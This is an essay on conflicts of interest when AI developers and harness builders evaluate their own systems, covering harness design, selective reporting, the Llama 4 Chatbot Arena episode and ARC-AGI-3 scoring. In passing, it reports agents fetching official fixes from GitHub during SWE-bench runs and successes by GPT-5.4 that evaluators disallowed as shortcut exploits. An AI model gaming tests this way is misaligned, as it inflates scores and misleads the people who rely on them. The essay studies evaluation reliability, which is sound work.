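# When the Developer Runs the Test: Conflicts of Interest in AI Research Written by a System's Own Operator

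## Models, harnesses and the people who run the tests

In operator-authored research on AI, the party that runs an AI system also writes the study of it. The operator may be a company reporting how its new model did on a set of programming problems, or one person who built an agent at home, tested it and posted a preprint. (Some companies' product terms use "operator" to mean a business customer who builds on their model.) Much of what outsiders know about AI systems comes from studies like these, and the operator has usually also written the software through which the system took the test. Operators tend to have money or reputation at stake in the result. This is a conflict of interest, a circumstance in which a secondary interest could sway a judgement that should serve another aim, in this case accurate measurement. The conflict matters even when nobody lies, because a score depends on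 many small decisions, and an interested party can make each of them in good faith and still favour the result it wants.

### One task, from prompt to score

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades the output by a rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which the AI has to fix code that lets people log in to a website with an empty password field. A problem like this, with defined inputs and criteria for success, is called a *task*.

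The *model* is the trained part, a very large set of numbers plus the code that uses them to continue text. It cannot open a file on its own. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Many papers call it a scaffold.

The attempt begins when the harness assembles a prompt from the task description, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as ones for reading files, editing them and running the site's tests. The model returns text. The harness then has to parse that text as a final answer, a request for a tool or a malformed string, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Suppose it is a request to read the login code. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the history and sends everything back to the model. An edit may come next, then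 a failed test, then another edit.

Someone had to decide in advance whether the harness retries a malformed request or lets the attempt fail, and what it does when the history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in. Some harnesses summarise the older part. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare harness and one of three that Liu and Han (2026) compared in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, stops. Otherwise the loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the attempt uses up its *budget*, a cap on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce).

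The *scorer* then grades the result. In Anthropic's example, two automatic tests check that the repaired site rejects empty and missing passwords. The test's designer could add a second language model that grades the code's quality against a rubric, or a check that the security log recorded a blocked login. What the scorer examines matters a good deal. For example, a scorer that checks only the transcript would pass a flight-booking agent that reports a booking at the end, even if the airline's database holds no reservation.

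*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness *h* as three procedures: *C* selects the text that goes to the model *m*, *U* handles the model's output and updates the state of the task, and *T* ends the episode. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*). A scoring rule *R* turns the record of the agent's attempt, *τ*, into a number *Y* = *R*(*τ*) between 0 and 1, so the score applies to the pair rather than to *m* alone.

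Writers use several related terms loosely. A *trial* is one attempt at one task. A *task set* is the whole collection of tasks, and Liu and Han call one pass through it, with one trial per task, a *run*. Anthropic distinguishes the "agent harness", the layer around the model, from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that launches the trials, records them and adds up the grades. Zhang and colleagues use "harness" alone for the layer around the model, as do Liu and Han.

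### What the number depends on

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as *B*(*M*, *H*), the score of model *M* under harness *H*, and complain that the published figure usually names only *M*. The walk through the login task suggests a longer list of arguments:

*score = f(model, harness, tasks, budget, scorer, runs excluded)*

Change any one of them and the number can change while the model stays exactly the same.

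A model's score depends on which tasks are counted. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Liu and Han ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on it in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The model solved 11 of the 45 hardest tasks in one run and 10 in another, about 24% at best, and it solved 69.7% of the rest. An author could truthfully report either figure alone as a result from SWE-bench Verified.

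The token budget also affects how well a model performs on a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tried.

The scoring rule can change a result more than the model or the harness can. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials. Its chance of succeeding in all of three trials is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding in at least one of them is, by the same arithmetic, about 98%. Both measures have good uses (a customer-service agent needs the strict one), but a reader has to know which one the author chose.

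The runs an author leaves out are the easiest part of a paper's argument to overlook, because a finished table does not show them. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. They also excluded trials that failed because of infrastructure faults, so one of their results is 19 of 43, although the task set has 45 tasks. That is 44%, or 42% if the lost trials count as failures. Both exclusions look right, and Liu and Han disclose both. But decisions about what to count can change a result much more. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once human reviewers disallowed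 successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between comparable models, while Liu and Han found that swapping harnesses mostly changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Reruns differ because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points. Each run therefore produces one of a range of possible scores, and an author who runs the test several times has several scores to choose from.

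*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) calls a score uninterpretable unless it comes with an account of how much the harness contributed. That seems about right for agents, but it is too strong for a quiz in which the model gets one question and returns one answer, because the harness contributes little there.

### Eight jobs and who holds them

Every published score involves eight jobs: building the model, building the harness, writing the tasks, running the test, scoring it, paying for it, writing it up and deciding what to publish. Each job could be done by a different party, but this rarely happens. The table shows who usually does each job in four typical cases.

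| Job | Company launch post | Paid contractor's report | Benchmark body's leaderboard | Lone researcher's preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the model | The company | The company | Many developers | Usually some other company |
| Builds the harness | The company | The contractor, often with the company's advice | The benchmark body, or whoever submits an entry | The researcher |
| Writes the tasks | An outside body or the company | The contractor or the company | The benchmark body | The researcher or an outside body |
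| Runs the test | The company | The contractor | The benchmark body or the submitter | The researcher |
| Scores it | The company | The contractor | The benchmark body | The researcher |
| Pays | The company | The company | The benchmark body's funders, or the submitter | The researcher or a grant |
| Writes it up | The company | The contractor | The benchmark body | The researcher |
| Decides what to publish | The company | The company, or both under contract | The benchmark body | The researcher |

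Real cases don't always fit these columns. Liu and Han point out that leaderboards mix harnesses, so a ranking of models is partly a ranking of the harnesses submitters picked. Outside testers can't always choose their harness freely. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on *elicitation*, the effort to get the strongest performance from a system, and asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness. The last row can also undo the rows above it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a hiring-software company, as evidence that a client who mediates publication can manipulate a hired consultant's work.

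How far a study counts as operator-authored depends on how many of the eight jobs the operator holds. In a launch post, the company holds seven or eight. A lone researcher publishing a preprint holds almost as many, six or seven, lacking only the model and perhaps the tasks. In the contractor's report, the operator may hold only three, but these include the money and the decision to publish. No particular number separates operator-authored research from other research, and some studies are partly both. For example, *Gender Shades*, a well-known study, tested three commercial products that classify faces by gender. According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), one of the two *Gender Shades* researchers came from MIT and the other from a company responsible for one of those products.

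The same companies write vendor marketing and much operator research, but the marketing gives readers less information. Liu and Han mention that one vendor, Zhipu AI, advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code with its own model held fixed. Such a claim becomes research when the vendor reports enough about the tasks, settings, repeat runs and exclusions for an outsider to challenge it. Launch posts often mix marketing and research, sometimes in one paragraph, so readers have to judge each claim separately.

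The line between operator research and ordinary academic work is harder to draw, because academics often test their own inventions too. The early harness papers on SWE-bench, as Liu and Han recount, each compared their own design with the others under a fixed model. Their authors also wanted their own designs to win. The two kinds of research differ in what they make claims about. A methods paper makes a claim about a design, which a rival can rebuild and try on another model. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a harness for small open models that run on a user's own machine, is a methods paper so far as its claims concern the design. If the developer of such a harness instead reported how well one agent had handled six months of errands, the claim would be about that agent as its operator ran it, and no rival could repeat those six months. Many papers make both kinds of claim.

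### First, second and third parties

People who write about AI policy usually sort evaluations by the tester's tie to the developer. First-party evaluation is testing by the developer, second-party evaluation is testing by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party evaluation is testing by someone with no such tie. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same categories in-house, contracted and independent.

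Other industries use "first party", "second party" and "third party" differently, which can mislead. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, the second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first party. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes the second party as generally the purchaser or user. Raji and colleagues add that some people would call the hired consultant a third party. The same contractor's report can therefore carry any of the three labels. Asking who paid for the report and who could have stopped it is safer than relying on the label.

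In ISO/IEC's usage, a label such as "first party" or "third party" applies only in relation to a given object, which AI writers tend to overlook. A lone researcher who wraps a commercial model in a homemade harness is a third party to the model and a first party to the agent. The researcher can truthfully describe the resulting preprint as an independent test of the model, but it is also a report on the harness by the person who built it.

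### Why operators do so much of the testing

Much of the testing that developers do on their own systems starts as ordinary engineering. In its guide, Anthropic advises teams to begin early with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to keep running them to catch breaking changes before users do. By the time a company launches a product, it already has test software and many scores, and publishing some of them takes little extra work.

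Outside evaluators have much less access. Before release, they can run a model only if the company lets them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. In January 2026 most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that evaluations take a lot of time and money and depend on data and logs that companies protect. The companies therefore largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results are published. Governments have mostly accepted this. Of the 136 provisions that *Mapping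 General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

Operators also have a respectable reason to run the tests themselves, because they know the system. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking exercises when the harness condenses the history as it grows, so an outsider who left that feature out would underrate the model. Underrating a dangerous capability is a worse mistake than overrating it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge developers' expertise under the motto "trust but verify", but they also judge that developers cannot adequately understand the technology's risks on their own.

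In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like an employee's, which should make early access easier. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. No such arrangement exists for an agent built by a lone researcher. The researcher often has the only working copy, and few strangers will spend a week and their own money testing it.

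## What a conflict of interest does to a result

A reader who can't repeat a test has to decide how far to trust the people who ran it. Medicine has had this problem for decades because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and the usual definitions of a conflict of interest come from that field.

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote the definition of a conflict of interest that later authors build on. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, described "a set of conditions" in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest. His examples, as quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), are financial gain as the secondary interest and a patient's welfare or the validity of research as the primary one. The US Institute of Medicine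 drew on Thompson's work for its own definition in 2009. Under that definition, given in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the circumstances need only create a risk of undue influence, so a critic doesn't have to show that the influence usually occurs.

An operator's interest in accurate measurement may compete with a secondary interest in sales, investment, promotion or reputation. The National Academies regard most secondary interests, including recognition and professional advancement, as legitimate within limits. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts people more. A lone researcher with no revenue can therefore have as real a conflict as a company. Secondary interests can also influence people unconsciously, and even small gifts may sway a decision.

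Bias is a systematic lean in the results, an error is a mistake that may push them either way, and fraud is deliberate deception. A score can be perfectly accurate even when its publisher has a fortune at stake, or badly wrong when it comes from a student with nothing to gain. A conflict of interest is a fact about the operator's situation, so it exists whether or not the operator is honest. The National Academies dislike the common distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts for the same reason, since outsiders can't see anybody's motives and can judge only the situation.

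They also set apart conflicts of obligation, in which two real duties collide. A developer that keeps its bioweapons test questions secret may have one, since it owes outsiders a chance to check the result and owes everyone some care about what it publishes. (The secrecy may also suit the developer, in which case it has both kinds of conflict at once.)

### The argument for a discount

The case for giving less weight to operators' results can be put in four steps:

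1. The operator gains if the result comes out a certain way.
2. The test leaves the operator many choices that affect the result.
3. The reader sees the choices the operator settled on, and not the ones it tried and dropped.
4. So a favourable report is weaker evidence than the same report from someone with nothing to gain.

Operators nearly always have some stake in a published score, but much less in a private one. A company that uses a test to catch faults before launch loses money if it fools itself. When the company publishes the score, it may be tempted to inflate it, though concern for its reputation restrains it to the extent that others could detect the inflation.

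Outside evaluators have interests at stake too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so its authors benefit if readers agree. Its conclusion is also stronger than the four steps can support, because they make an operator's report weaker evidence but not worthless.

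The claim about choices is hard to dispute for AI agents, because budgets, scoring rules and exclusions can change a score so much. The claim would be weak for a test with a fixed harness, an official scorer and one permitted submission.

Studies differ most in what they disclose, which the operator controls. Liu and Han disclosed the runs they threw out, so a reader can redo the calculations. *Selective reporting* means publishing some of the runs, settings or measures tried and leaving out the rest. It can happen without any intent to deceive. An engineer who spends a week improving a harness will naturally publish the last version's score and think of the earlier ones as debugging.

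Marking down an operator's score also assumes that the operator's hidden choices tend to favor its own interests. If operators dropped runs at random, the score would be less precise, but readers would have no reason to mark it down. Whether people with a stake in a result do make choices that favor it is an empirical question, and medicine has the most data on it. If they do, bad results that an operator reports about its own system deserve extra weight, because the operator had an incentive to leave them out.

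Researchers who hear this argument often feel accused. Some point to their record, and others ask critics to judge the work regardless of who paid for it. The National Academies answer that outsiders usually can't establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. They add that most people who rely on a finding can't judge its validity themselves, or can do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, with a plausible reason for each option.

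I think the author's stake in a result matters mainly because the reader doesn't know how the result was selected. A score of 80% from the only run is different evidence from a score of 80% that was the best of ten, whoever the author is. A reader who has to guess which happened has reason to discount an operator's score, but the discount should shrink as the operator reveals more. Nobody doubts a checked mathematical proof because its author wanted the prize, and a critic who has every log of an evaluation and still objects only to the author's employer has no argument left.

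Operators can also reply that they know best how to get good performance from their system. This is a strong reply when the claim is that a system *can* do something. If the operator's agent repairs a program and the repair works, the operator's motives hardly matter. They matter more when the claim is a success rate, because the operator chooses which attempts to count. They matter most when the claim is a comparison, because an operator may have tuned its own system for months and its rival's for an afternoon, in which case its expertise widens the gap between them.

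### How much selection can change

Suppose an operator tries ten harness settings that are actually equally good. Each score varies randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of runs land within 2 points of it. Ten such runs typically span about 6 points. This amount of noise is realistic, since the ten runs of one unchanged setup that Liu and Han cite had a similar span.

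A single run is right on average. The best of ten is not. For a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the largest of ten independent draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

*expected excess = 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points*

An operator who publishes the best of ten runs therefore reports a score about 3.1 points too high, although the system has not improved. The best of two runs would add 1.1 points and the best of fifty would add 4.5, so most of the gain comes from the first ten. All ten runs fall below the true value only once in 1,024 times, so the operator needs little luck to get an inflated score.

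Real settings differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, as the noise does, the winner of ten scores about 4.4 points above the average setting, and about half of that lead is real. The operator can estimate how much is real by running the winning setting again, and can then publish the new score.

Selection does more harm when the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a new memory tool helps an agent at all. Let the reader start with a 30% belief that it does. A test detects a real benefit 80% of the time (its *power*) and reports a benefit that isn't there 5% of the time (its *false-positive rate*). After one test with a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

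*0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 87%.*

Now let the operator run ten independent tests and report any success. If the tool is useless, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the tool works, a success is practically certain. The reader's belief should rise only to

*0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 52%.*

Readers rarely know which of these procedures produced a paper's result. The third row of the table applies to a reader who thinks the procedures are equally likely.

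| What the operator did | Chance of a positive report if the tool works | Chance if it doesn't | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one test | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| Ran ten and reported any success | Almost 100% | 40% | 52% |
| One or the other, with equal odds | 90% | 23% | 63% |

The unpublished results can matter more than the published one. If a reader learned that exactly one test in ten had succeeded, the probability they assign to the tool working should drop below 1 in 100,000, because a tool with a real benefit would almost never fail nine tests of this power. These figures assume independent tests. Results from ten attempts on the same tasks are partly correlated, so they usually give the operator less chance of a lucky success than ten independent tests would.

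### When a low score pays

A developer benefits from a high score in a launch post, but may benefit from a low one on a test for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or weapons, because a high score may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Every choice that could raise a score can also be made in a way that lowers it. The developer can allow fewer tokens, skip the retries or stop looking for better prompts, all of which also save money. The gain from a larger token budget in the UK hacking tests suggests how much such choices could lower a score.

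The lowest of ten equally good runs likewise reads about 3.1 points too low. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test has the same power and error rates as before. One negative test should lower that chance to about 8%. If the developer tests ten times and reports any negative result, it should fall only to about 28%, because a model with the ability will test negative at least once in ten tests 89% of the time.

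Operators claim to know their systems best, but that is less reassuring when they test for dangerous abilities. A success proves that the ability exists, but a failure may only show that nobody tried hard enough, and an expert is as well placed as anyone to know which tests to avoid. Still, a reader can't assume that every developer wants a low score on these tests. An alarming result advertises a powerful product, and a researcher who studies dangerous behaviour gets more attention for finding some. Readers therefore have to work out what the developer and its researchers stood to gain from each figure separately.

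### Evidence from medicine and psychotherapy

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has the largest body of data on whether studies tend to favour their sponsors' products. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated by Lundh and colleagues in 2017, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. On harms, four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, but the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsored studies reported favourable results more or less often.

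The usual checks for poor method did not explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies reported satisfactory blinding more often, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that standard checklists miss. That is plausible, but sponsorship was not assigned at random, and companies may mostly pay to test drugs that already look promising. Cochrane graded the evidence as moderate on efficacy and low on conclusions.

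More recent trials show a similar pattern at higher rates. Among 409 industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. But these were the most cited trials, and successful trials probably attract more citations, so neither percentage describes trials in general.

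Psychotherapy researchers are a closer match to the lone AI researcher, since their stake is often belief in their own method. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 randomised trials from 30 meta-analyses. Two of the researchers read each trial's introduction, methods and references without looking at its results, and rated whether any author had an allegiance to the therapy, for example by having invented it. The team then divided the odds ratio in the allegiant trials by that in the others. The result was 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66), and a value above 1 means that the therapy looked better when its adherents ran the trial.

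The ratio rose to 2.39 (interval 1.15 to 4.99) when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. This is roughly the position of someone who builds a harness and runs the test, although the estimate rests on only six meta-analyses. Allegiance made no detectable difference in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as specified (0.99), but it did in trials without such a check (1.54). That is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit AI evaluations, though the two intervals overlap widely. Dragioti and colleagues also found no clear effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied kind, and in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the trials without allegiance had the better results.

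*The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that cause may also run the other way, with researchers preferring a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked. It also cites Munder and colleagues, who examined 79 head-to-head comparisons from 48 studies and found that allegiance was more strongly associated with outcomes in studies with poor methods. One likely way allegiance affects outcomes is that therapists put less effort into a treatment they don't believe in. An AI developer who runs a rival's model with default settings is similarly putting less effort into it.

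*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* treats allegiance as an ordinary tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and describes trials in which proponents of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. AI companies could do the same by letting a rival tune its own model before a comparison.

The paper also cites research suggesting that awareness of allegiance may reduce its effects. Experiments on financial advice are less encouraging. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When the experimenters disclosed this arrangement, those advisers inflated their advice further, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A game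 with coins is quite different from a research paper, but it shows why declaring a conflict is a poor substitute for listing the runs. Readers who see only the declaration have to guess how much to discount the result.

### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

The best-documented AI case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model. The scale resembles the Elo ratings of chess, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

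In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised it with a high Arena score. The score belonged to a different version, "optimized for conversationality", that Meta had not released. In the previous section's formula, Meta changed the *model* and kept the name. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the results "fake", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. The label on the Arena entry included the word "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

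An unverified post accused Meta of mixing benchmark questions into Llama 4's training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI group, replied that this was "simply not true" and blamed the uneven quality that users saw on early implementations that still needed fixing. He did not address the special Arena version in his statement, which VentureBeat printed.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him more fully, saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." LeCun had his own conflict of interest, because he was starting a company built on a competing approach. He had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do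 with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remark deserves some weight because it fits what outsiders had already established about the Arena entry, but it is weaker evidence about the other benchmarks, where he gave no details.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a practice that extended well beyond one model. The study combined records of 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that LMArena let providers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10, while the academic laboratories had none. The conference version no longer names Meta, but reports that one provider tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

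This kind of private testing is another example of the best-of-ten problem. Singh and colleagues show that the best variant's expected score exceeds an ordinary variant's whenever luck affects scores. In their simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one by entering more variants. They also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the live site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

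LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the experiment is not evidence that the scoring system is faulty. But a provider with many variants can exploit that overlap. If the margins are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high.

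Estimates of the advantage differ widely. Singh and colleagues put their simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena replied that they had chosen the assumed spread among variants arbitrarily, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It correctly added that the gain fades as new votes arrive after release, just as rerunning a winning harness removes the luck from its score. LMArena's answer is the better one, because a large simulated gain mostly reflects how different the variants are assumed to be. A provider that finds its best model by testing has also found a real difference in quality.

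Besides another chance at a lucky score, each private variant gives the developer prompts from Arena users. Singh and colleagues saw their share of prompts rise from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. When they trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

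Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They acknowledge this and say that their experience submitting models prompted the study. LMArena, which was defending its own product, said that every provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. It also promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

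That label would address the luck in the winner's score. Singh and colleagues had also asked for every variant's score to be published permanently. Willison thought LMArena's first replies missed the point that a provider could still enter dozens of models and leave the weak results unpublished, so nobody else could use them to judge how reliably it builds good models.

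## How the choice of harness changes a score

Meta's Arena score misled readers because it belonged to a model they couldn't download, but a score for the right model can mislead them just as badly if they know nothing about the harness that produced it. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. Their score depends on how many levels they complete and how few actions they need, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time.

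The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines an AI's score on a level as (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the AI takes. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 "Semi-Private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send through the companies' servers during a test.

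### What the original harness discarded

In the paper, ARC Prize promised an official leaderboard without a harness, meaning without tools or strategies built for the games. Some software still had to show the model each screen, a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells written out as text, and pass on its moves. The model reasoned in private and then replied. The software carried out the last action named in the reply and kept the reply for the next turn.

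OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness did not keep the model's private reasoning and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 screens. One late level of a game called vc33 takes people about 50 actions. A model could therefore lose the record of how a level began before finishing it, unless it kept copying its notes forward.

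ARC Prize kept the software so bare because it had concluded that a score from a handcrafted harness reflects the builder's cleverness more than the model's. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and then tried those harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. The 97.1% score also shows that the model had no trouble reading the screens or sending moves.

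At release, no leading model scored above 0.5%. But the bare harness suited some models better than others. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only the name of an action. Because only the reply carried over to the next turn, these models started each turn with almost no notes. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite notes. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000, so the official scores from before and after June come from slightly different harnesses.

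### OpenAI's two settings

By late July, Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. OpenAI examined Sol's attempts, blamed the harness and published its own results on 29 July with two settings changed. The first, *retained reasoning*, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, so the model can see its earlier plans as well as its moves. The second, *compaction*, summarises the history when it gets too long instead of truncating it.

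On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and it trains its models with their reasoning retained. Sol had therefore learned to rely on retained reasoning, which the official harness removed.

This was operator-authored research, since OpenAI built the model, changed the harness, ran the test and wrote it up. The gain reflects both settings together. OpenAI also set its history limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, though it says this makes little difference because most of the text is grids, which take about one token per character.

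A bigger problem arose when other people used Sol's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the Semi-Private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its paper and again in June, but its current testing policy describes them as harder. A score on one set is not a sound estimate of a score on the other.

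François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. In remarks that The Decoder added to its article, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue" but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

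### Twelve scores for one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the Semi-Private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

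| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
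| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at full effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses (public games included), the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

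The 99.9% is the best of six results. The average of the six is 98.3%, so choosing the best one added less than two points, and OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the order within the adapter column may be mostly luck. The 62.7% is also the best of six, but choosing the best matters much more there because the Standard scores go as low as 17.5%.

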